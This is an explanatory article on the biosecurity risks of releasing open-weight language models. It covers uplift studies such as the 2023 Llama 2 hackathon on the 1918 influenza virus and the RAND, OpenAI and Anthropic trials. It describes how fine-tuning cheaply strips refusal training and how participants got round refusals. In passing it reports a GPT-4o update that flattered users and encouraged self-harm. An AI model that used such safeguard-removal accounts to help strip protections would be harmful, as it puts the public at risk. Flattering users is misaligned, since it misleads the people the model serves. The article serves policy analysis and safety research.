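# Biosecurity risks of publishing language model weights and model details

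## What releasing a model means, and where biology comes in

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let people send in questions, while others let anyone download the model. The biosecurity debate over publication is mostly about whether downloadable models make it easier to cause a pandemic on purpose, how much easier, and whether the benefits of openness are worth that risk. Similar questions apply to other things developers publish about their models, such as training methods and test results.

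### Weights and control

A language model takes in text and computes what text should follow. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine the result. *Background*, a chapter of the July 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes weights as the numerical values that a model learns in training. The developer runs the model over trillions of fragments of text, and the training process adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The weights store whatever the model has learned about history, cooking or virology. Anyone with the weights, suitable hardware and some code can run the model.

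Users of a hosted model reach it through a website or a software interface and have no access to its weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A developer that publishes weights gives up three kinds of control.

The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use by checking who its customers are, filtering questions and answers, and banning accounts that keep asking about pathogens. The developer can't see how a downloaded model is used, because it runs on the user's own machine or a rented one. The developer can ship filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch them off.

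The developer also loses the power to block or update the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

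Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a small set of data, takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. This is a large part of why open weights are useful. A hospital can adapt a model to its own records, and a university can adapt one to a language that the developer ignored. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. *Public Safety*, another chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Not every attacker has to repeat this work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single modified copy, once shared, can give many people a model with weakened safeguards.

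Safeguards on hosted models can fail too. Users find prompts that get around them, and researchers have undone them through the fine-tuning services that developers offer. But the developer of a hosted model can notice this and respond. The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. The hardware requirement is a real obstacle for someone with a laptop, but probably a smaller one for someone willing to rent computing power.

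### Refusal training and irreversibility

Developers usually train a model to decline harmful requests. This refusal training comes late, and it changes the model's responses more than the knowledge stored in its weights. Casper and colleagues summarise the evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training on a large and varied body of text, and that later attempts to remove or substantially change this knowledge have had little success. A model that declines to answer a question about a virus may therefore still have the answer in its weights.

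On a hosted model that can be tolerable, because users can't alter the weights and the developer has other defences. On a downloaded model the refusals are often the main defence, and the user can train them away without teaching the model any biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them onerous. Data filtering, which keeps hazardous text out of the training data, is an attempt to avoid this problem. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data eroded a model's refusals.

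A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights at any time, but can't retrieve them once others have copied them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can delete a file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral AI distributed the weights of its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

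NTIA observed that most research on what models can do uses models that have already been released, so evidence strong enough to justify holding one back might arrive only after its release, when it is too late to undo. The obvious remedy is to test before publication, using the model that an attacker would end up with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

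### What developers can publish, and why they do

"Open source" is the popular name for downloadable models, and it is usually wrong. Most of them come without the training data or the code that produced them. A developer can decide separately about each of these:

- the weights;
- the code, both for running the model and for training it;
- the training data, or at least a description of where the data came from and how the developer selected it;
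- the training method, including the model's architecture and the steps that shaped its behaviour;
- evaluation results, meaning how the model did on tests of ability and safety, which developers often summarise in a document called a model card.

A company that never releases a model's weights can still publish many other details about the model. A developer can also limit access to the weights to vetted researchers, or release them in stages, watching for problems before it widens access.

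The case for openness is substantial. Tse and colleagues give the fullest list of benefits, though some of them have a stake in openness because they work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. People with no such stake make most of the same points. Many of them put research first. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model with enabling independent safety research on a system near the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims, which matters a good deal for claims that a model is safe. Organisations with confidential data, such as hospitals and banks, can run a model without sending that data to anyone. Developers can build cheaply on an existing model. Users also depend less on a handful of firms, and more than 20 companies made this competition argument to US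 policymakers in an open letter in July 2026.

None of these benefits is specific to biology, and none shows whether a particular model is safe to release. Judging that requires looking at what a biological attack involves.

### From an idea to an attack

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) uses the phrase "biorisk chain" for the sequence of steps an attacker must get right. Authors divide the chain differently, but it generally has four stages: planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work, and release. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) label the stages by the kind of barrier an attacker faces, and the labels show where a language model is likely to matter.

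Planning mainly requires information, which a language model can help provide. Early sceptics argued that a chatbot adds nothing to a search engine because most of this information is public. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, disagrees. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an explainer published by Transformer in early 2026, he contrasts asking a question and getting a synthesised answer with searching for the pieces of information oneself and probably failing to find them.

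An attacker needs physical materials, which text can't supply even if it offers advice, and institutions can control access to them. For example, companies that sell DNA and RNA can screen orders and customers whether or not any model's weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such screening among the measures that could blunt AI-enabled attacks, but warns that evidence on how well these measures work is sparse.

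Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Experts disagree most about whether language models can make up for a lack of it. The traditional view is that someone without bench experience will fail however good the instructions are. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center argue that language models can substitute for some of that experience by helping a user reason through procedures and work out why something failed. Both views can be partly right, because a model can help diagnose a failure in words but can't give the user manual skill.

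Releasing a weapon poses its own practical problems. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a chemical weapon, and attacked the Tokyo subway with it in 1995. The attack killed 14 people, far fewer than it might have, because the cult's members had not worked out how to disperse the sarin. Researchers know least about these later steps. Anterola and colleagues found that most tests of AI models measure planning and parts of the laboratory stage, and that the field has no agreed way to measure help with the steps that follow.

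The attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success in the earlier ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the four chances are 50%, 20%, 5% and 20%, which gives an overall chance of 1 in 1,000. A model that made planning perfect would raise this only to 2 in 1,000, while one that raised the laboratory stage from 5% to 25% would raise it to 5 in 1,000. So a chatbot that only answers biology questions well may matter less than it seems to, and the risk depends heavily on whether text can make up for missing skill.

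Anterola and colleagues attach two cautions to this reassurance. First, an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage, in which case a single small number for that stage understates the risk. Second, the physical barriers are weakening as laboratories automate and specialised biological design tools improve. These tools, which predict or design proteins and other biological parts, are a different kind of system from language models, though an AI agent can increasingly operate them for a user. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, made the basic point in October 2026 that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long pathway.

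### Uplift, marginal risk and added harm

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does at a task with a model than with other available sources alone. For example, a model that only repeats what is in a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

A related concept, marginal risk, is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Under NTIA's approach, the risk has to exceed that of similar models with closed weights, that of other technology such as search engines, and that of weights already in circulation. Because of the last comparison, a model may give a great deal of uplift over the internet and still add almost no marginal risk, if an equally capable model has been downloadable for a year.

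This reasoning is sound for one release but less so for a long series. If each developer compares its model only with a competitor's latest, each added risk can look small while the total keeps growing. NTIA itself warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another. One way to avoid this problem is to fix the baseline. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. The pace of open releases makes the choice of baseline more important, since advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*.

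Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as a product of three terms: how many people attempt an attack, their chance of success, and the harm if they succeed. If a model changes only the chance of success, the harm it adds is

added harm = N × (P₁ − P₀) × H

where N is the number of people who try in a year, P₀ their chance of success without the model, P₁ their chance with it, and H the harm from a successful attack. If the model also tempts more people to try, or makes an attack worse, one has to work out the full product with and without the model and subtract. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the harm from catastrophic terrorism the same way. For the spread of AI capabilities to terrorists, its assessment is that a higher success rate is highly likely, greater severity is a realistic possibility, and more attempts are unlikely, which gives some support to the short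 version of the formula.

Anterola and colleagues treat the way a model is released as a multiplier on the harm it adds, with a public hosted service set at 1. Restricted access puts the multiplier below 1, and open weights can push it above 1 because people can copy the model, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues don't give a value for biology.

N is small even though many people are qualified. American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the worst biological attack in modern US history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Few people have both the skill for such an attack and the wish to kill strangers. The worry is that AI could give the skill to people who already have the wish.

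Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated this risk for lone attackers. He split it into six factors: the number of people with the education and money, the share who could succeed in a laboratory, the share who would also manage the operational side, the share who would want to, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. He then assumed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helped with operational planning. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from about 2,000 a year to about 14,000. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

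Righetti's higher figure is very uncertain. Its 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the low end equals his central estimate for a world without the AI. Anterola and colleagues explain that more careful modelling won't fix this, because nobody has observed enough sophisticated biological attacks to check any of the terms, and the inputs are structured expert judgement. Righetti's figures also assume no further mitigations. This fits open weights better than hosted models, because a developer can add safeguards to a hosted model later, but DNA screening and public health defences would still apply to both.

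Experiments can measure only one of the three terms, the chance of success, and only in part. Researchers can ask people to attempt a harmless stand-in for one of the stages, let some of them use a model, and compare the results. They can also test whether a model with its refusals trained away will supply information that the original withheld. The organisers of a 2023 hackathon on the 1918 influenza virus did roughly this.

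## The 2023 hackathon on the 1918 influenza virus

In 2023, Gopal and colleagues, some of whom were at SecureBio, asked volunteers to pretend to be bioterrorists and question a language model to find out how someone could obtain and release the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. They reported the results in *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* and concluded that it will.

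The virus suited the exercise because scientists had reconstructed it and published its genome in 2005, and because it is probably much less dangerous than it used to be. Gopal and colleagues judged it unlikely to spread today, since so many people have some immunity. They cite a 2010 study of immune responses that work against both the 1918 virus and the 2009 pandemic strain, as well as conversations with virologists.

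### The 2005 decision to publish

The 1918 pandemic killed an estimated 50 million people. Decades later, researchers pieced together the genome of the virus from preserved tissue, some from old autopsies and some from a body frozen in Alaska. In October 2005, Jeffery Taubenberger and colleagues described the final three genes in *Nature*, and Terrence Tumpey and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had rebuilt the whole virus at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and infected mice with it. All of those mice died, some within three days, while mice given an ordinary flu strain from 1991 survived, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1* (2005).

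The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US panel that had first met only that June, reviewed both papers before they appeared. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, *Science* had already consulted senior health officials, who thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. Michael Leavitt, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, then insisted at the last minute that the board review the work. The board unanimously endorsed publication. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, maintained that the journal could and would have published the work even if the board had opposed it, because the research wasn't classified.

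The heads of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the CDC made the official case for publication in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (Fauci and Gerberding, 2005). They argued that the findings would help scientists watch the H5N1 bird flu then circulating in Asia for signs that it was adapting to humans, and might lead to new drugs and vaccines. They added that the techniques were not new and that a worldwide ban on such research would be impossible to enforce. They called the benefits "certain" and the risks "theoretical", which seems lopsided, since the drugs and vaccines were still only a hope. Elias Zerhouni, who directed the National Institutes of Health, was more careful. According to minutes from the NSABB (2005), he thought giving the sequence to hundreds of well-intentioned laboratories was worth the risk, but he also said that there is no absolute threshold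 for weighing the two.

Critics thought the decision reckless. Richard Ebright, a bacteriologist at Rutgers University, said that Tumpey's team had built, and told others how to build, "perhaps the most effective bioweapons agent now known". In *A recipe for destruction*, the inventors Kurzweil and Joy (2005) compared the genome to the design of an atomic bomb. They thought publishing the genome was even more dangerous, because the virus would be easier to make, requiring no plutonium or enriched uranium, and could kill tens of millions of people or more, against up to a million for an atomic bomb in a modern city. As a compromise, they proposed that scientists publish particular insights, such as the effect of a single mutation, and share the full genome only with colleagues who gave security assurances. They accepted that nobody could now take the genome back.

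The critics were probably too alarmed about this particular virus. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* (2012) gives several reasons to doubt that the 1918 strain could cause a pandemic today. People have since been exposed to related strains, health services give out hundreds of millions of flu vaccine doses a year, and antibiotics now treat the secondary infections that killed many victims in 1918. But these reasons have little bearing on whether to publish the genome of a virus to which nobody is immune.

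The board became less sure of its 2005 decision. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) notes that it had decided quickly and without much public debate, and Paul Keim, a board member, later said he wished it had taken longer (*Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, Scientific American, 2012). The board's next big case was two papers on making H5N1 transmissible between mammals. This time it tried something like Kurzweil and Joy's compromise, recommending in 2011 that journals print the conclusions and send the methods only to approved scientists. It dropped the plan in March 2012, after hearing that export rules and freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly.

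By the time of the hackathon, the 1918 genome had been public for 18 years. A model that helped someone understand it would draw on open literature, which affects how much of the resulting risk one can attribute to the model.

### How the hackathon worked

Some of the same researchers had earlier run a classroom exercise in which students without graduate training in science asked several chatbots, including GPT-4, how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them a fair amount of information. The hackathon focused more narrowly on what people can do with a model once its weights are public.

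Seventeen people took part, with knowledge of biology ranging from college to graduate level. The organisers told them to make their pretended intentions as clear as possible, and 11 did. Questions that openly mention mass murder are a good test of refusals because they are plainly not innocent. But a real attacker would presumably be less open about their intentions, so the exercise may have made the original model's refusals look more protective than they are.

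Each participant worked with two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights that Meta had released that year. The organisers called them "Base" and "Spicy". "Base" still had its safeguards and refused many requests, although researchers normally use "base model" for a model that has not yet gone through refusal training. "Spicy" was an "uncensored" version that would answer almost anything, and the organisers had also fine-tuned it on virology.

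Participants put each question to both versions and based their next question on the more helpful answer. They could also search the web for papers and other material that the models mentioned but couldn't supply. They had between one and three hours.

To score the results, Gopal and colleagues first identified several feasible ways of obtaining the virus from websites and scientific publications. They made a private checklist of the key information required for every step of each one, then compared it with the chat logs in which participants had stated their malicious intent.

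The checklist measures whether information appeared in a conversation. Participants did not have to show that they understood it, and they did no laboratory work. Of the four stages of an attack, the hackathon tested planning and the parts of the other three that can be explained in words, but not manual skill.

### What the participants found

The original model usually refused, and the uncensored one usually cooperated. No participant obtained everything on the checklist, but one came very close.

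The uncensored model provided facts, summarised scientific papers, suggested search terms and estimated budgets. It also made frequent errors, including invented citations and scientific facts, and participants lost considerable time to them.

When participants had failed to get a key piece of information, the researchers asked the uncensored model for it themselves. They concluded that the model could guide a user through the most accessible route in about 30 minutes, provided that the user could recognise and ignore wrong answers. This is a major qualification, because someone who can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones in virology may not need the model.

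The expert questions are still informative if kept separate from the hackathon itself. They tested what the model contained, while the participants' logs tested what people with some knowledge of biology could get out of it in an afternoon. A model can contain a great deal that such people never manage to extract, because they don't know what to ask or which answer to believe. When an expert question fills a gap in a participant's results, it shows that the missing item was in the model and that the participant didn't find it.

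Too few people took part to estimate reliably how often an attempt like this would succeed. If the sample is the 11 openly malicious participants, one near-success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 41% (a standard 95% interval). No one succeeded completely, but the true rate of complete success could still be one in five. These are also rates of collecting information, not of carrying out a successful attack.

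### What it cost

The study's cost figures are probably its most useful result. Someone outside the group had already spent about $200 making an uncensored version of Llama 2 and had shared it online. The organisers started from that version and spent about $20 tuning it on virology. Training the original model had cost an estimated $3–6 million, so removing its safeguards cost between 1/30,000 and 1/15,000 as much.

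Meta paid nearly all the cost of putting knowledge into the model, and making that knowledge available to anyone who asked cost only $200. Most users would not have to spend even that, because they can download the uncensored version for free. Gopal and colleagues add that outsiders had removed the safeguards from some models within days of their release. Llama 2's refusals would therefore not have been much of an obstacle to an attacker with little money and no skill in machine learning.

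The effect of the $20 spent on virology tuning is harder to judge. *Propaganda or Science*, a critique from late 2023, recounts complaints by the essayist and others that the first version of the paper trained a model on openly available virology papers and then blamed the model for knowing virology. The second version reported that the tuning did not appear to change the model's overall performance. The organisers had not published a comparison of the uncensored model with and without the virology tuning, so readers cannot check this claim.

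If the tuning did nothing, the complaint is much weaker, because the model must have learned its virology during ordinary training. The essayist also concludes that if a little fine-tuning can't teach a model virology, a developer could leave virology out of the training data and publish the weights safely. One $20 attempt on a model that already knew the subject is too little evidence for that conclusion, though later researchers have tested the idea properly.

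### From Llama 2 to future models

Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models had arguably not yet reached the point at which uncontrolled release does more harm than good, but that future models would. They did not claim that Llama 2 was a serious threat. In an online discussion of the paper, one co-author said its central claim was never that Llama 2 is better than a search engine. The co-author thought Llama 2 probably was better, but was quite uncertain, since its mistakes might cancel out its convenience. The group was revising the paper to distinguish more clearly between present and future models.

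So the argument depends on an extrapolation, which has roughly four parts:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can cheaply remove its safeguards.
2. Later models will know more biology than Llama 2 and make fewer mistakes.
3. Lack of knowledge, or of someone to explain it, is an important part of what stops people from making biological weapons.
4. Therefore, publishing the weights of later models will let many more people obtain pandemic viruses.

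The hackathon supports the first step well, at least for safeguards like Llama 2's. The paper extends the conclusion to all models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", which an experiment on one model from 2023 can't establish. The experiment tested safeguards that teach a model to decline, and didn't test a model that had never learned the dangerous material.

The second step was a reasonable forecast that published models would follow GPT-4, a hosted model that was already much better than Llama 2 in 2023. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that published models have since come within several months of the best proprietary ones. The experiment also gives the forecast some indirect support. The participants failed because the model made things up and because they didn't know what to ask. AI companies had strong commercial reasons to fix both problems, since invented facts annoy ordinary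 customers too. When a model makes fewer errors, its users need less skill at spotting them, and the 30-minute estimate depended on a user with that skill.

The third step is the weak one, because the hackathon provides no evidence on whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back. A critic in the same discussion said that complete instructions don't make an untrained person competent, and that detailed protocols which hardly anyone could follow have already been published. The author replied that future models would also suggest how to acquire skills, act as a laboratory tutor and help interpret results. That prediction may well be right, and it would make the third step much more plausible, but the hackathon didn't test it because it involved no laboratory work.

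A related problem is that the two models differed in little besides their refusals and some virology tuning that seems to have had no effect. The conclusion is about whether a developer publishes the weights and how capable the model is, but the organisers didn't compare an open-weight model with a hosted one, or a weaker model with a stronger one. A colleague of theirs at SecureBio, writing in a personal capacity, thought the paper mixed up the claim that publishing weights lets others remove the safeguards with the claim that models without safeguards already help people towards a pandemic. This colleague thought the paper had demonstrated the first claim well and should have left the second to a study with a control group.

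If only the first claim is true, a released model is as dangerous as its knowledge allows, and a weak model may not be dangerous at all. Developers could then test each model before deciding whether to release its weights. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who conceived the study with Gopal and others, drew a broader conclusion and called on developers not to release the weights of future models.

### What a search engine could have done

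Most critics objected first to the missing control group. Every participant had both the uncensored model and the web. No group had the web alone, so the results can't show how much of the checklist people would have found without a language model. The organizers had compiled the checklist from public sources, which shows that experts can find the information that way, but not how much of it the participants would have found.

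*Propaganda or Science* says that anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models on biosecurity grounds should have evidence that the models supply information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is a significant obstacle. If some other obstacle accounts for 99.9% of the difficulty, a perfect tutor removes only the remaining 0.1%. The hackathon did not test whether either condition holds.

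People who worked on biosecurity disagreed about what a control group would have found. The colleague at SecureBio guessed that people with only web access would have done considerably worse, but mentioned a prediction market that put the chance of this at only 17%. The colleague also pointed out that even a good control group wouldn't settle the matter, because outside a hackathon an attacker could take a class, read textbooks or pay an expert. RAND was already running a controlled study, and later trials have compared models with the internet much more carefully.

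Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argued that language models make information easier to get, by simplifying it for non-experts and gathering it in one place, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". They did not claim that the information is otherwise unattainable. People often use chatbots, for example, for things they could have looked up.

This argument is stronger than some critics allowed. If half of the control group would have given up in real life, the fact that the group eventually found the same information doesn't show that the model made no difference. In the formula for added harm from the previous section, ease can raise both the chance of success for those who try (P₁) and the number who try (N). One author made the second point explicitly. Someone who wants to cause mass harm might spend a couple of hours with an uncensored model, become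 convinced that biology is a realistic option, and set to work. Without the model, that person might never have considered it.

The hackathon also couldn't show whether a model leads more people to attempt an attack, because the organisers assigned everyone the same goal. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* considered more attempts unlikely. A confident but unreliable model might also have the opposite effect by sending would-be attackers down useless paths, as Llama 2 did when it took up several hours of the participants' time.

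The essayist shows that the argument from ease would also apply to web search. He imagines that nobody invented good web search until 2020, and rewrites a paragraph from the hackathon paper with "Google search" in place of language models. Search also simplifies information, gathers it in one place and saves people from going through printed journals, yet few people would conclude that society should ban it. This doesn't show that the argument from ease is wrong. Search engines probably did make some crimes easier, and society accepted that because the benefits were enormous and the added danger was small. The comparison shows that the argument needs an estimate of how much easier language models make misuse, which the paper didn't provide.

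Another objection is that comparing the original Llama 2 with the uncensored version measures willingness to answer and does not measure uplift. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model nothing new, so the original must have had the same knowledge behind its refusals. Defenders of the study can reply that this is what they wanted to show, because refusals were the only barrier between the user and the knowledge, and publishing the weights gave the user control of that barrier. Both sides are correct, but they are addressing the two separate claims that the SecureBio colleague identified.

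The essayist also questions the group's funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded several of the organisations citing this line of research to argue for restrictions. He suspects that the foundation was paying for work that would always reach the same answer. The paper does acknowledge its funding, and a funder's opinions don't make a result false. But part of his complaint holds whatever the motives were. If the uncensored model had been useless, the group could still have said that future models would be better. The experiment could have reassured people about Llama 2, but it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the paper's main conclusion.

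One commenter on the essay accepted that current models weren't much use to terrorists and that the existing studies were poor, but argued that supporters of openness should be troubled because biological knowledge is dual-use. If a future open-weight model is good enough to help cure cancer, it will probably be good enough to help make a weapon, so the largest benefits and risks are likely to arrive together. Another commenter wanted evidence that AI is more useful for weapons than for other work, pointing out that nobody bans paper because weapons laboratories use notebooks. A third rejected that comparison and thought the question should be whether a class of models helps attackers more than it helps defenders. The hackathon didn't test this, because none of its participants worked on defense.

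### What the authors withheld

Gopal and colleagues didn't publish the checklist or the detailed chat logs, and they selected which model answers to print so as to avoid spreading information hazards. They defined these as information that could cause significant harm and is not readily available elsewhere. Readers with a legitimate interest could ask for additional logs, and the team would consider each request individually.

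This is close to what Kurzweil and Joy had wanted for the 1918 genome, with the general findings made public and the details reserved for people with a good reason to see them. It was much easier to arrange in 2023 than it had been for the NSABB in 2011, because the authors held the only copies of their logs and did not have to reconcile several countries' laws. They could not restrict access to the uncensored model in the same way, because it was already on the internet.

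Withholding the checklist seems sensible, but it means outsiders can't check how demanding it was, whether its items were the important ones, or how close the most successful participant came. They also can't run the simplest test of the critics' main objection, which would be to see how much of the list an ordinary person could find with a search engine.

The policy is also in some tension with the rest of the paper. If everything in the logs was easy to find, it wasn't hazardous by the paper's own definition, and the paper could have included it. If it wasn't easy to find, the model had added something beyond the open web, which the critics denied. The most likely explanation is that the individual facts were public but scattered, and that a transcript which collected and ordered them would have saved a malicious reader a lot of work. This is consistent with the paper's argument about ease,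 and it suggests that the researchers took that argument seriously enough to apply it to their own publication.

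## Trials that compare language models with the internet alone

The participants in the 2023 hackathon had both an uncensored model and the web, so nobody could tell how much the model had added. Researchers usually solve this problem with a control group. They divide volunteers at random, give one group the internet and the other the internet plus a language model, and set both the same task. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so if the group with the model does much better, the model is the likely reason. Researchers can use the internet-only group's results to estimate P₀ in the formula for added harm, and the other group's results to estimate P₁, but only for the stage of an attack that the task imitates.

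### Two trials from January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the results of a trial of this kind, which RAND already had under way when the hackathon paper appeared. RAND put researchers into teams of three and asked each team to pose as attackers and write a plan. The 12 main teams worked on four scenarios, ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

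Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan got a biological score B and an operational score O, and its overall viability was the geometric mean of the two:

viability = √(B × O)

This punishes lopsided plans. A plan with a 9 and a 1 gets a 3, where an ordinary average would give it a 5.

Plans from the internet-only teams scored 3.52 on average, slightly higher than the 3.30 for teams with models. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. RAND's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of a model, so the trial is decent evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against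 a modest one. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than the model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model. Two, whose members had little experience of biology or language models, came last and third from last among the 15 teams. The third, whose members were good at getting round refusals, came first. But judging by its chat logs, its biology score seemed to come from careful reading of scientific papers, and its plan was not put through the panel discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

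The trial's main weakness as evidence about open weights is that its models could refuse requests. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. Someone with downloaded weights could remove those refusals, so the trial is better evidence about hosted models than about published ones.

OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). In it, 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 student-level participants each answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Specialists from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. Each question concerned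 a different biological agent, so that the answers wouldn't form complete instructions for any one of them.

Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant under OpenAI's threshold, which was stricter than usual because it had made many comparisons, and that makes false positives more likely. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also argued that significance tests mainly protect against false alarms, while in this field missing a real danger may be much worse.

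The experts gained more than the students, but the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered everything, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals. The trial therefore can't show whether the experts gained more because of their expertise or because their model didn't refuse. The research version is the better guide to what an attacker could do with open weights.

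OpenAI's control group showed that more dangerous material was available online than its staff had expected, including troubleshooting advice. OpenAI concluded that attackers are more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise than by a lack of information. Walsh (2024) rightly warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either trial as conclusive. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023.

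### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's early results were similar. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates the trials, lists a 2024 trial in which 30 experts got no significant benefit from Claude 3. The next year's models did better.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so this trial is closer to the conditions of open weights than RAND's. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with the more capable Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported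 the two Claude groups' results as 1.70 and 2.53 times the control group's. Every participant still made critical errors.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was acceptable, but close enough to the limit that Anthropic felt unable to rule out serious uplift. Anthropic released the model under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

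These ratios depend heavily on the control group's score. Because the control group averaged 25%, a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial. That average also had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. Opus 4's score would give a ratio above 5 at the bottom of that margin and about 1.7 at the top. The difference of 38 percentage points is large and easier to interpret, but it measures the quality of a written plan, and Anthropic regards text-based trials as much weaker proxies for real-world performance.

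People using later models produced better plans. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a virology planning trial in which the control group averaged 27% and the best group with Mythos Preview averaged 68%. The ratio is again about 2.5, although the two trials are probably not directly comparable. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6.

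Few other companies have run such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one, apparently not counting OpenAI's work on GPT-4. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had none, although they publish weights and so have less power than other developers to correct a mistake after release.

People who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out. In 2024 Anthropic also ran a small laboratory trial, described in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), in which eight people attempted basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than many people think, and helped pay for a much larger trial.

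### The laboratory trial of 2025

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest and longest randomised trial to date of whether language models help beginners in a real biology laboratory. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026.

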